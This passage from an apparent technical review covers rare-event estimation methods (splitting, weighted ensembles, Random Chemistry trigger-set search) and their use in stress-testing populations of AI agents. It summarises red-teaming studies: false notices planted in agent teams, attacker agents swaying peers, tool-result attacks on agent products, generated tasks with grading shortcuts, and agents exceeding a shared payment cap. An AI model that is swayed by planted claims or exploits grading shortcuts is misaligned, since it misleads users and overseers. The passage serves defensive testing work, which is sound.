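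Once the initial conditions are set, this cascade involves no chance, so copying it halfway would only repeat it. Li and colleagues therefore copy the initial conditions and alter them slightly. They convert each condition to a standard normal variable z and replace it with

0.8z + 0.6z′

where z′ is a fresh draw. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the new value also follows a standard normal distribution, so the alteration does not distort the probabilities. The simulator then runs again from the start. If the cascade no longer passes the current level, the method goes back to the old conditions.

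With 2,000 samples per level and levels set adaptively at the top 20%, splitting took 103 seconds, compared with 956 for 100,000 plain Monte Carlo runs. But plain Monte Carlo was more precise. The event had a probability of 0.0058, so plain Monte Carlo had a relative error of about 4%, while the formula for independent samples gives about 8% for splitting. Plain Monte Carlo could have reached 8% in about 265 seconds, so splitting was at most about 2.6 times faster at equal precision. The speedup was probably smaller, because splitting uses slightly altered copies, which are not independent. A modest speedup is expected for an event that happens once in 170 runs.

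The estimates varied widely with the starting point. Removing other lines first gave probabilities from 0.0004 to 0.0477. Increasing the capacity of each wind and solar plant from 50 to 100 megawatts raised the probability from 0.0058 to 0.053, but at 200 megawatts it fell to 0.014. An estimate for one initial fault, or one mix of agents, may therefore be of little use in predicting the probability for another.

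Computing a progress score can also take more time than it saves. *A Large Deviation based Splitting Estimation of Power Flow Reliability* (Wadman, Crommelin and Zwart, 2015) estimated how likely fluctuating supply and demand were to overload a line within an hour on a 14-bus grid. For an overload with a probability of 2.5 × 10^-4, plain Monte Carlo would have needed 33 times as many runs as splitting for the same precision. But each splitting run took about 32 times as long, because the score required an optimisation at every time step, so the method saved almost no time. A simpler approximation of the score reduced the computing time for a given precision by about a third. For another line, with an overload probability of 6 × 10^-11, plain Monte Carlo would have needed about ten million times as many runs, so the time spent computing the score hardly mattered. Testers of AI agents would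 face the same trade-off if they had to use a language model to score the progress of every run in every round.

### When splitting copies the wrong runs

The ideal progress score is the probability that a run in its present state will end in failure. Nobody knows this probability, but any score that ranks states in the same order works equally well. The number of affected agents doesn't quite give this ranking, because 25 affected agents are more dangerous in round 5 than in round 48, when the cascade has almost no time left to spread. A better score would also account for the time remaining.

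A hidden early condition is more damaging. Suppose a false record can reach 100 agents only if one very well-connected agent picks it up early, which happens in one in 500 of the runs that reach 10 agents. The tester can't identify these runs from the count of affected agents. The 172 states saved at the first level contain 0.34 of them on average, so 71% of experiments will include none and estimate zero. An experiment that includes exactly one will give about 3 × 10^-5, which is three times too high. The tester would need about 2.5 million runs at the first level to bring the error down to 10%, which would remove most of the advantage over plain Monte Carlo. The tester could reduce the problem by counting the contacts of affected agents instead of the agents themselves.

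Wadman, Crommelin and Zwart measured how much a poor score can slow the estimate. In a case with two strongly correlated power sources, they compared their score with the obvious alternative, the distance from an overload. The shortest path to an overload required an unlikely combination of changes in the sources, so splitting on distance kept copying runs that were close to failing but unlikely to fail. For the same precision, it took over 60 times as much computing time as splitting on their score and 11 times as much as plain Monte Carlo.

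The poor score also tended to give estimates that were too low. With ten successes per level, 100 estimates averaged 3.3 × 10^-6, while the true value was about 3.8 × 10^-5. The method is unbiased, but its average depends on occasional very high estimates, and 100 repetitions did not include enough of them. With the better score, the average was correct even at ten successes per level.

Failures in separate regions cause a related problem, which the 2014 study by Wadman and colleagues shows in a simple example. A randomly moving point starts at −2 and fails if it reaches either 4 or −6 within a set time. It has to cross a barrier at 0 to reach 4, but is then much more likely to get there. The probability of failing on the right is 3.5 × 10^-3, compared with 2.5 × 10^-6 on the left. A score based on the distance to the nearer failure still favours the left at first. Of the 100 successes at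 each level, 67 were on the left at the first level, 8 at the second and none at the third or fourth, so much of the early copying was wasted.

Their remedy, separated splitting, estimates the two probabilities in separate experiments. The first ignores the left-hand failure. The second copies runs that move left and discards any run that ever reaches the right-hand failure, so no run is counted twice. The tester then adds the two results. In a version with a higher barrier, where the two failures were about equally likely, ordinary splitting had a relative error of 119%. The figures for the separate experiments imply a relative error of about 22% for the summed estimate.

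Separated splitting works only if the tester knows the regions. For an agent ecosystem, a falsification or AST search could find some of them, such as cascades that begin with a supplier's false price or a faulty payment tool. The estimate could still miss failures that neither search had found.

Some failures have no intermediate stages to copy. If a cascade starts when three particular tools fail in the same round, and outages are independent, no earlier state makes the cascade more likely. Splitting then produces the coincidence only by chance, as plain Monte Carlo does, so importance sampling is the better choice for that step.

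### Partial replies from a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, so a half-written reply is an unfinished run that a tester can copy. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026) uses a variant of splitting that also keeps some unpromising runs. The method starts N replies, each with weight 1/N. At set intervals it sorts the partial replies into groups, gives each group about the same number of copies, and divides the group's total weight equally among those copies. The estimated probability of failure is the total weight of the replies that end in failure.

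Suppose 990 of 1,000 partial replies look harmless and ten look dangerous. After the copying, there are 500 of each. Each harmless-looking reply has a weight of 0.00198, and each dangerous-looking reply has a weight of 0.00002. The weights account only for the copying, because the model generates every token with its normal probabilities.

The estimate is unbiased however the replies are grouped, even at random, but the grouping affects how many samples the method needs. One experiment used a small story-writing model (33 million parameters) and an opening that led to a toxic story with probability 1.24 × 10^-5. A gain of 2 means the method needs half as many samples as plain sampling.

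| How the method grouped partial stories | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|
| By the model's internal activations, then by toxicity (best version) | 2.16 |
| The same, with activations from other layers | 2.02 and 1.01 |
| By toxicity alone | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.18 |

The toxicity score did worse than plain sampling because a story's first few words rarely show how it will end. The activations carry some information about what the model is likely to write next. Grouping the stories by toxicity alone would have required about 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling, and grouping them at random about 5.6 times as many. The best version only halved the number of samples needed. Retraining achieved far larger gains, several hundredfold, on other rare events, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

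The researchers also tested Weighted Ensemble on larger models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the three main examples were harmful replies with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. Weighted Ensemble came closer to the reference values than two importance-sampling methods, but these events are common enough for plain sampling to work well. In the disinformation category, 2.9% of Weighted Ensemble's samples were harmful, hardly more than the 2.6% from plain sampling. The results therefore don't show that the method makes rare failures easier to measure in models of this size.

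Weighted Ensemble's clearest advantage appears when testers change the definition of failure after the runs are finished. In another story experiment, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold, which made the event almost seven times as likely, and reused the old samples. The versions of Weighted Ensemble that used activations were off by 1% to 2%, while the importance-sampling estimates were about 60% too low because their proposals concentrated on the original event. Someone testing an ecosystem might well make a similar change, for example by deciding that 60 affected agents are already too many.

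### Which errors matter most

If one method usually overestimates a probability and another usually underestimates it, which is better depends on how the tester measures error. Parulekar and Liu examined this in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), using small language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input makes a given token the model's top-ranked token, for tokens where this probability is between 10^-9 and 10^-5.

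They used adaptive splitting, but copied activations instead of text. The progress score is the target token's score in the model's output minus the highest score of any other token, so the event occurs when this difference is positive. After each level, small random changes make the copies differ. The method accepts only changes that keep the progress score above the level, and favours activations that are plausible under a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs. Small changes are easier to make to activations than to text, but some of the resulting activations may not correspond to any possible input. Errors in the fitted distribution also make the estimates less accurate.

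The main competing method, quadratic logit decomposition, divides activations into two parts and recombines them as if the parts were independent. It tends to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Multilevel splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. On a measure that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, it did better on the one- and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates were penalised more, because it tended to overestimate.

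One such measure, the Itakura–Saito loss, assigns a penalty of ln m + 1/m − 1 to an estimate that is m times too high, and m − 1 − ln m to one that is m times too low. For m = 10, the penalties are 1.4 and 6.7. Squared relative error penalizes overestimates more, as the tests of Iterative Unalignment showed. For a developer deciding whether to release a system, an underestimate would usually be the worse error, so it makes sense to choose the measure before comparing methods.

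The Itakura–Saito loss gives an infinite penalty to estimates of exactly zero, which are common in this field. Earlier work avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. Their reference values are still uncertain because they come from a finite sample of 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion. A token with a probability of 10^-9 appears only about four times in that sample, so its reference value has a relative error of 48%.

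### What it takes to copy an ecosystem

In the Weighted Ensemble experiments, the state to copy was just a prompt and a partial reply. Copying a population of 200 agents requires much more:

- every agent's memory, including its conversation history, notes and any plan it is carrying out;
- messages in transit, and any that agents have received but not yet read;
- the state of every tool, including databases, shopping carts, unfinished payments, rate limits and current outages;
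- the simulator's clock and its list of scheduled events.

An incomplete copy of the simulation's state changes the estimated probability without causing a visible error. Suppose a run reaches 10 affected agents while 40 more messages carrying the false record are on their way to other agents. If the saved state leaves out those messages, the restored runs will be less likely to reach 25 affected agents, and the final estimate will be too low. Real outside services cannot be copied, so the tester has to replace them with simulated ones.

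If the tester cannot save a state directly, they may be able to rebuild it by replaying the run from its recorded model replies and tool results. Another option is to copy disturbances instead of states, as Li and colleagues do. The tester could redraw a tenth of a run's tool outcomes from their normal probabilities, rerun the whole simulation, and keep the change only if the run still reaches the level. Every attempt then requires a full run, and the agents' own randomness must come from seeds that the tester can save and redraw in the same way.

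The tester can check the copying before relying on it. If the agents run locally, a restored state with its original random numbers should continue exactly as the original run did. Replies from hosted models vary, so the tester can instead compare two groups of runs that have reached the first level, letting one group continue uninterrupted and saving and restoring the other at that point. If 5% of the uninterrupted runs reach 25 agents but only 3% of the restored ones do, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the saved state is missing something.

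## Finding the smallest sets of faults that start a cascade

Splitting estimates how likely a cascade is, but an engineer also needs to know which faults to prevent. In the purchasing example, those faults aren't obvious from a failed run, because perhaps only three of its 100 or so tool failures mattered.

A *minimal trigger set* is a set of initial faults that starts a cascade, but would not if any one of them were missing. Preventing any fault in the set therefore keeps the set from starting a cascade. Minimal trigger sets can differ in size. If a cascade starts only if tools A and B both fail or C, D and E all fail, both sets are minimal. A, B and C together are not a minimal set, because A and B start the cascade without C. Protecting A prevents the cascade that A and B would start, but C, D and E can still start one.

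Most research on finding such sets concerns power grids. Because operators run grids so that no single failure causes a large blackout, the search begins with pairs. One standard model of the Polish grid has 2,896 lines and transformers, which form 4.2 million pairs and 4.0 billion triples. At 0.4 seconds per simulation, one computer would need 19 days to test every pair and 51 years to test every triple.

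### Starting with too many faults

Random Chemistry avoids testing every combination by starting with a large set that causes a blackout and shrinking it. Eppstein and Hines, in *A “Random Chemistry” Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*, adapted it from a proposal for finding small groups of reacting molecules in a large mixture. A later version, which Rezaei, Eppstein and Hines, in *Rapid Assessment, Visualization and Mitigation of Cascading Failure Risk in Power Systems*, applied to the Polish grid, goes like this:

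1. Choose 80 lines at random and simulate their simultaneous failure. If there is no large blackout, choose another 80.
2. Draw 40 of the 80 at random and simulate their failure. Repeat until a draw causes a blackout.
3. Continue in the same way with 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5 lines, always drawing from the last set that caused a blackout. If 20 draws at any size cause none, go back to step 1.
4. Among the last five lines, test every pair, then every triple, then every set of four. The first to cause a blackout is a minimal trigger set. If none does, the five lines together are one.

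Suppose the 80 lines contain only one trigger set, a pair. A random half includes both lines with probability (40/80) × (39/79), or about 25%, so it takes about four draws on average to include the pair, and 20 draws succeed more than 99% of the time. For a triple, the probability is 12% per draw and 92% over 20 draws. For a set of five, it is 2.7% per draw and 43% over 20. The method is therefore more likely to find small sets. It is fast because a few simulations eliminate half the candidates, so the number of stages grows only with the logarithm of the starting size.

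The starting set can be random because 80 lines contain 3,160 pairs. The Polish grid has 540 trigger pairs, about one in every 7,800 pairs, so a random set of 80 lines contains 0.4 trigger pairs on average. It also contains, on average, more than one trigger triple.

Eppstein and Hines counted a blackout as large if it cut off at least 10% of the grid's connection points from the main network. They needed about 150 simulations to find each pair of faults that triggered a large blackout, compared with about 12,500 if they had chosen pairs at random. Each triple took about 250 simulations, compared with about 150,000 at random.

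They also examined the shortcut of ignoring lines that carry little power. Leaving out lines below 50 megawatts would have missed 12% of the trigger pairs they found, 49% of the triples and 83% of the sets of five. Minor lines often complete a set that contains a major one. A tester who leaves out the less active agents in an AI ecosystem could miss triggers in the same way.

### From trigger sets to risk

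Rezaei and colleagues defined a large blackout as the loss of at least 5% of demand. A million runs of Random Chemistry found 123,883 minimal trigger sets. These included all 540 pairs that trigger a large blackout, which the researchers confirmed by testing every possible pair. The runs also found 38,212 triples, an estimated 57% of all such triples, based on how often the search returned sets it had already found.

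They then used these sets to estimate risk, defined as the average size of a blackout, counting moments without one as zero. A set's contribution is

(size of the blackout it causes) × (product of its lines' failure probabilities)

They added up the contributions and scaled up the total for triples to account for undiscovered triples. The product includes cases where other lines also fail, so the formula assumes that further failures do not change the blackout's size. In their 2014 study of the same grid, Rezaei and colleagues tested this assumption by adding every possible third line to every trigger pair. The assumption raised the total risk estimate by only 0.6%.

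The Random Chemistry estimate settled after about 100,000 simulations, or 11 hours on a laptop, while plain Monte Carlo had not fully settled after 20 million, or 92 days. In the 2014 study, after a million simulations each, the 95% interval was 44.5 to 62.8 kilowatts for Monte Carlo and 50.1 to 50.4 for Random Chemistry. The Random Chemistry interval is slightly too narrow, since the estimate later moved to 50.5 as the estimated number of triples changed, but the error is still less than 1%.

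Trigger pairs, with or without additional failures, accounted for 99.2% of the estimated risk, so the missing triples hardly matter here. The estimate assumes that lines fail independently. Clarfeld, Eppstein and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk from Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Failures* that modest correlation between nearby lines raised the risk from pairs by 225% at the level of demand where risk was highest.

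A few lines appear in a large share of the trigger sets. One line belonged to 146 of the 540 pairs, and the sets that include it accounted for about 29% of the total risk. Rezaei and colleagues picked the three lines whose failure probabilities affected risk most and rescheduled the power stations as if those lines had half their real capacity. This cut the estimated risk by 61% and reduced the number of trigger pairs to 320. Operating cost rose by 1.9% according to the abstract and conclusions, but by 1.6% according to the results. Halving the three lines' failure probabilities instead, for example by cutting back trees, would have reduced the risk by 33%.

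Trigger sets also change with the state of the system. The grid had 39 trigger pairs at 75% of peak demand, 540 at 100% and 378 at 115%. When demand rose by one percentage point, about 11% of the pairs stopped being triggers on average. An agent ecosystem may change more than this whenever a developer updates a model, so a list of its trigger sets could go out of date quickly.

### Group testing

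During the Second World War, Robert Dorfman proposed screening soldiers for syphilis by testing their blood samples in mixed groups. A negative result would clear the whole group, and only a positive one would require further tests. This technique is called group testing, and Clarfeld and Eppstein (2019) point out in *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests* that Random Chemistry is a form of it. They compare Random Chemistry with a more systematic method called SIGHT.

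SIGHT puts the starting faults in a random order and uses binary search to find the shortest initial stretch of the list that still causes a cascade. Suppose there are eight faults, and the trigger set is faults 3 and 6. The first four don't cause a cascade, the first six do, and the first five don't, so fault 6 must be needed. SIGHT keeps it, discards faults 7 and 8, and searches the first five again with fault 6 always included, which identifies fault 3. Faults 3 and 6 cause a cascade by themselves, so the search ends.

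On a model of the western US grid with 12,706 lines, SIGHT needed a median of 56 simulations per trigger set, compared with 68 for Random Chemistry. But SIGHT took longer, 149 seconds compared with 134, because it simulated more blackouts, and each could take up to 29 times as long to simulate as a harmless set of failures. With AI agents, SIGHT would probably be faster, because the tester can stop a run as soon as the failure event occurs, while harmless runs last all 50 rounds.

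Clarfeld and Eppstein also found that Random Chemistry worked best with starting sets of 96 lines, although earlier work on a similar grid had used 320. More than 97% of the 96-line sets caused no blackout, but rejecting them took little computation. The smaller size made the method about twice as fast.

Both methods assume that a set containing a trigger set will also cause a cascade. This is usually true of power grids, but an extra failure can prevent the cascade by splitting the grid into separate parts that keep working. These exceptions cause errors in SIGHT's binary search. About 10% of the trigger pairs it found first appeared as part of a set of three, so SIGHT has to check the smaller subsets at the end. Random Chemistry is less affected, because after a misleading result it usually only has to draw again.

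Neither method samples trigger sets evenly. The most common line appeared in 30% of all trigger pairs but only about 20% of the pairs the searches found. An engineer who ranks components by how often they appear in the results may therefore underestimate the worst ones.

### Building a set one fault at a time

The opposite approach is to start with no faults and add them. The closest problem with a well-developed theory is influence maximisation, where the goal is to choose k starting points, or seeds, in a network so that something spreads as far as possible on average. David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos formulated the problem this way in 2003 and proved that it is NP-hard, so no known efficient algorithm always finds the best seeds.

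In their independent cascade model, an agent that adopts a false record gets one chance to pass it to each contact, with a fixed probability. A greedy algorithm picks the seed with the largest average spread, then the seed that adds most to it, and so on. Its result is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible. If the best five seeds would reach 100 agents on average, the greedy choice reaches at least 63. (The guarantee is slightly weaker when the tester estimates the spread by simulation.)

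The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, or submodularity, which means that adding a seed to a set never helps more than adding the same seed to one of its subsets. This holds because, if we decide in advance which contacts would pass the record on, each seed reaches a fixed group of agents. A new seed then adds only the agents that the others don't already reach.

Fixed thresholds break this. Suppose 148 agents act on a false record only after hearing it from two contacts, and agents A and B are in touch with all of them. As a seed, A or B alone reaches nobody else, but together they reach 150 agents, including themselves. Agents C and D each have one contact that believes anything, so each reaches two. With a budget of two seeds, the greedy algorithm chooses C and D and reaches four agents instead of 150. (If the model draws every threshold uniformly at random and the contacts' influences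 add up, the average spread has diminishing returns again, and the guarantee holds.)

A minimal trigger set of two or more faults is all-or-nothing in the same way, because it causes no cascade until every fault in it is present. Random Chemistry therefore starts with a large set and works downwards. A tester can check which model fits an ecosystem by exposing an agent to one source and then to two. If one source persuades it 30% of the time, two independent sources should persuade it 51% of the time. A much higher figure, such as 90%, would suggest a threshold.

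### One bad message in a small team

In small teams of AI agents, a single fault can be enough to start a cascade. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one plausible but outdated notice in the instructions of one agent in a team of three or four. In five of the six popular frameworks they tested for building such teams, every agent relied on the notice in every run. In the sixth, an average of 89% of agents did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread. However, agents are trained to follow their instructions, so an ordinary mistake in a message may spread less easily.

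In the two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the others, the error reached the whole team when it started with the coordinator. When it started with another agent, the average infection rate was 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other.

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in teams of four, six and eight agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. One agent in each team, the attacker, persistently defended a wrong answer. The researchers measured how often agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one, using questions that the team got right without the attacker. Across six language models, the rate in teams of six was 65% with the attacker at the centre of a star-shaped network, 33% when every agent could talk to every other, and 24% with the attacker at the edge of the star.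 Larger teams were generally more resistant, but size helped less when the attacker was at the centre.

They explain this with a model in which each agent's opinion is a weighted average of its original view, its current view and its contacts' views. If agents ultimately give equal weight to their original view and to their contacts, and treat all contacts alike, the attacker's opinion has a weight of 58% in the average final opinion of a six-agent star with the attacker at the centre, and 31% in a fully connected team of six. With 200 agents, the weights would be 50% and 1%. If this extrapolation held, one bad agent could still sway a large population from a central position, but a well-connected population without a centre would fail only if several faults occurred together. A search for trigger sets would then be much more useful. The experiments stopped at eight agents, so they can't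 confirm this.

Xie and colleagues fitted a different model, in which each contact that holds the error independently passes it on with probability β in each round. The model predicts early growth if βρ > δ, where δ is the rate at which agents drop the error and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents can read whose messages. For a one-way chain of agents, ρ is zero, so the rule predicts no growth. But in their test of a five-agent chain, a planted codeword reached 92% of the agents. The rule is therefore unsafe for screening networks without loops, and Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic.

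Their defence shows how knowing the influential positions can save effort. It compares each claim in a message with claims already confirmed, and blocks any that contradict them. In the mode that checks least, which labels uncertain claims and lets them through, 89% of final outputs were free of the planted error. Verifying uncertain claims from influential agents raised this to 93%. Verifying all uncertain claims raised it to 94%, but used nearly twice as many tokens per usable result.

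### Shrinking a cascade among 200 agents

These experiments start with one known error and do not search for combinations of faults. A tester could search for them by applying Random Chemistry to a cascade that another search has found. If the run contained 100 tool failures, the tester would rerun it with a random 50 of them, then 25, 17, 12, 8 and 5. Finding three failures that together trigger the cascade would take about 50 runs, or $500 at the price assumed earlier, if the same failures always produced the same outcome.

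But the same faults don't always produce the same outcome, so the definition of a trigger set needs a probability. For instance, a set might count if it causes a cascade in at least half of all runs, but in fewer than half when any one fault is removed. Suppose the three failures cause a cascade 60% of the time, and any other set causes one 1% of the time. If a run misses a cascade during the shrinking, the tester only has to make another draw, so one run per draw is enough, though the tester should allow more than 20 draws. A chance cascade is more harmful because the search then follows the wrong faults. The tester should therefore repeat any run that cascades, say ten times, and accept the set only if at least three of the repeats cascade. This rule rejects a real trigger set about 1% of the time and accepts a harmless set about once in 9,000 times. With ten runs for every pair and triple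 among the last five faults, the total is roughly 300 runs, or $3,000.

Extra faults are also more likely to stop a cascade among agents than in a grid. If a false record can spread only through one agent, a fault that silences that agent protects the other agents. A random set of 80 such faults among 200 agents silences that agent 40% of the time, and the test then shows no cascade, even if the set contains a trigger. With 20 faults, this happens only 10% of the time, which is another reason to start with a smaller set.

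Timing multiplies the number of possible faults. In the grid studies, all the initial failures happen at once, and Eppstein and Hines acknowledge that they did not test other orders or timings. In the purchasing example, 200 tools and 50 rounds give 10,000 possible faults, and a random set of 80 faults contains any particular pair about once in 16,000 draws. The tester could first keep each chosen tool down for the whole run to find which tools matter, and then shorten the outages. This would miss cascades that need a tool to fail and then recover.

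A false message is harder still to treat as a single fault, because its effect depends on the wording. Xie and colleagues found that a false claim inserted into a message as a plain statement rarely reached the team's final output, but a version reworded to sound more credible reached it in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. Testers should therefore record the exact text of any message in a trigger set, and try several rewordings before concluding that a message is harmless.

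## Using language models to write stress scenarios

Every search so far has chosen from disturbances that the tester listed beforehand. For the 200 purchasing agents, these were mostly tool failures, so no search could have found a cascade that begins when a supplier goes bankrupt. A language model can propose such an event. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) makes a similar case for using language models in financial stress tests, where traditional methods have difficulty representing pandemics, energy shocks and other disruptions that fall outside the data their models are built on.

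A language model can write the whole sequence of events in a supplier's insolvency, including the liquidator's letter, because its training data include many accounts of insolvencies. The supplier stops delivering, its offers leave the catalogue, refunds stop, and the liquidator writes to customers. A random search that made each of these four changes independently with probability 0.001 per round would produce all four together about once in 10^12 rounds. The agents would still have no letter to read, because the search changes only numbers.

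### One scenario, from risk to result

In this invented example, a tester wants to know whether a true message can start a cascade because agents misread it.

1. Describe the risk. The tester gives the model the usual failure event (100 agents acting on one false record) and the suspected cause. The scenario may change suppliers' stock, prices and messages, but not the agents' instructions.
2. Generate a scenario. In the first draft, a supplier becomes insolvent in round 10, but the price tool keeps listing its goods at half price until round 50.
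3. Turn it into configuration. A program converts the draft into timed events, such as "round 10: supplier 14 stops delivering". If the draft names a supplier that the simulator lacks, the program reports an error.
4. Check validity. The tester runs the draft with scripted agents, which need no model calls. Careful agents look up every offer before buying, and careless ones copy any record they receive. Only the careless agents should cause the failure. Here the careful ones cause it too, because the price tool misleads them. The tester rejects the draft and tells the model why.
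5. Run the corrected scenario. In the second draft, the price tool marks the offers as withdrawn from round 10. In that round, 20 customers receive a letter promising to honour existing orders at the listed price. The letter is true, but an agent could take it to mean that the offer is still open. This draft passes the check, and 20 runs with the real agents cost $200 at the price assumed earlier.
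6. Score the runs. At most 35 agents act on the false record in any round. The logs show that many recipients misread the letter, but their contacts looked up the offer and corrected them.
7. Revise from the result. The model now chooses a supplier whose customers share many contacts, so that other agents hear the same claim from several sources. The new draft passes the check, and six of 20 runs end in a cascade.

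Only one in 100,000 ordinary runs cascades, so six cascades in 20 runs are not due to chance. If the result were less clear, the tester would rerun the scenario to rule out chance.

### Generators that test one agent

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) bases its generated scenarios on examples written by people. For each of 16 kinds of risk, a specification describes how the failure happens, the limits of the agent's authority, and what safe and risky behaviour look like. Experts then write seven complete scenarios, and a language model expands them into 100 candidates. Automated scoring and rules select 60 of these, limiting how many share a theme or setting. Adding the experts' seven gives 67 scenarios per risk and 1,072 in total, about a tenth of them written by people.

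In one scenario, an agent reviews a building permit. A summary says every inspection passed, but the source records show the fire-safety inspection is still pending. Another language model plays a user who presses for speed. The agent opened the source records in its first turn but still closed the permit in its third. Across 12 agents, an average of 47.1% of episodes ended with an unsafe verdict. For most kinds of risk, the agents did better when their instructions stressed the limits of their authority.

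*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents VERA, a system in which a language model reads published research and builds lists of harms, attack methods and environments such as email or payments. VERA combines an entry from each list into a goal, such as exposing a repository's credentials through a code-hosting service. It then writes a starting state for the environment and a program that checks whether the harm occurred. VERA stores the set-up as a script and replays it exactly, so every agent faces the same situation.

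The resulting collection has 1,600 cases in 124 risk categories. In tests of four agent products, including Codex and Claude Code, average success rates reached 93.9% for attacks that controlled the user's messages and altered some tool results. VERA adds a category only if at least five papers or attack scenarios support it, which excludes fanciful risks but also risks that nobody has described yet.

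Both collections are fixed once written. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses each result to choose the next test. For each risk category, the method records the number of tests n and failures f, and draws a random number from the distribution Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1). The category with the highest draw usually gets the next test. For an untested category, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After ten tests, the draws average 0.08 if none failed and 0.33 if three did. The search therefore concentrates on categories where failures are frequent but still tries those it has rarely tested. It must also vary each new test, for example by changing the setting, language or role.

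For every model with a baseline, CART found a higher failure rate than replaying the original cases unchanged. On tool-using agents, replay found almost no failures. But CART needs a model to write each test, and its failure rate counts repeated failures. In the agent tests, one weakness, the registration of malicious tools, dominated both the tests and the failures. The comparison therefore shows that adaptation finds more failures per test, but not how many more kinds of failure it finds. Zhang and colleagues point out that the rates also do not measure how often failures happen in deployment.

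These three systems test one model or agent at a time.

### Invalid scenarios and one-off failures

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), another system for single agents, shows how many generated tests are defective. A language model built new tasks from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks. Each new task comes with a reference solution and a program that marks the result. The program must pass the reference solution and fail an attempt that does nothing. A separate agent then reviews the task but cannot repair it.

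About two-thirds of the 1,451 attempts to build a task failed. The executable check rejected 349 drafts, and the reviewer rejected another 638. The most common defect, found in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. The executable check missed these shortcuts because it runs only the reference solution and an agent that does nothing, neither of which uses a shortcut. The scripted purchasing agents have the same limitation, because they reveal only the defects that careful or careless behaviour exposes.

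The researchers tested 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. They collected 1,244 explained failures and grouped them into 536 described types. Two people accepted the description assigned to a failure 90.0% of the time and rejected a similar but wrong one 83.3% of the time.

ProbeAgent also checks whether an explanation holds beyond the original task. It writes "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting, for example from a spreadsheet to a database query. Of the 94 explanations with at least three siblings, 20 recurred in two-thirds or more of them, and 48, just over half, recurred in none. For the purchasing agents, a sibling scenario would replace the liquidator's letter with a product recall or a change in delivery policy that is just as easy to misread.

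### Scenarios for groups of agents

The closest work to a population test is *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026). In one of its simulated companies, five service agents can each compensate a customer within their own limits, and a finance agent reviews larger requests. Total payments must stay below a shared cap. Payments recorded in the ledger exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and at least once with each of the ten models tested. Testing a single agent would have found nothing wrong, because each payment could be within that agent's limit. The researchers designed the companies themselves, then used language models to diagnose recorded failures and repair the workflow. A separate agent reviewed each repair. After the repair, payments stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs.

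*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) generates the scenarios automatically. The system takes a description of a behaviour, such as betrayal, and changes a game's rules, players or instructions to create an opportunity for it. Of 436 pairings of an existing game with a behaviour, 177 (41%) became working tests. The yield for newly written games was lower, at 25.7%. Construction cost about $210 per behaviour. In the 57 cases that allowed a comparison, the changes raised the rate of attempts at the behaviour by 10.9 percentage points on average, but they had no clear effect on covert coordination.

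Fig involves several players but measures only one, and the others are there to create the opportunity. Reviewers found fully scripted opponents realistic in 13 of 30 episodes, compared with 29 of 30 when a language model handled everything except the planned action. A population test can't script the other agents this way, because it measures their reactions too.

A stress scenario can change what agents see instead of adding a dramatic event. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the only change was that agents could see how often others had recommended each song, the recommendations became extreme, unpredictable and less tied to the songs' own appeal. A scenario generator for populations should therefore be able to vary what each agent sees, as well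 as write events.

Cost is another obstacle. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026), which simulates runs on a digital currency, uses language-model agents to discover scenarios. In its large experiments, it replaces these agents with simple programs that imitate them at a thousandth of the cost. The programs can reproduce only behaviour that the researchers have already measured. Apparently, no study published by early December 2026 has used a language model to write scenarios and then tested those scenarios on hundreds of interacting language-model agents.

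### Getting past familiar stories

A tester who asks a language model for 1,000 crises may get the same few repeatedly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models repeat themselves in open-ended writing, and that different models give similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that much of the measured similarity comes from the models answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they accounted for this, but changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. Varying the prompt is therefore worth trying before adding a second model.

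Diversity-seeking search varies the scenarios systematically. A widely used algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible scenarios into a grid and keeps the best one in each cell, including weaker ones that an ordinary search would discard. For the purchasing agents, the grid might have four kinds of event and five sizes of initial audience, making 20 cells. The search picks a stored scenario, has the language model alter it, and runs the result. The new scenario replaces the one in its cell if it comes closer to a cascade. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a grid of five kinds of edit and five sizes, and notes that the method keeps the strongest attack in each region even when it is far from the strongest overall.

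In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) ran more than a million tests on chat safety and in-car assistants. Guided search found substantially more failures than random search in nearly all of the 18 set-ups. With diversity as an added goal, the search found fewer failures but covered more types in all three case studies.

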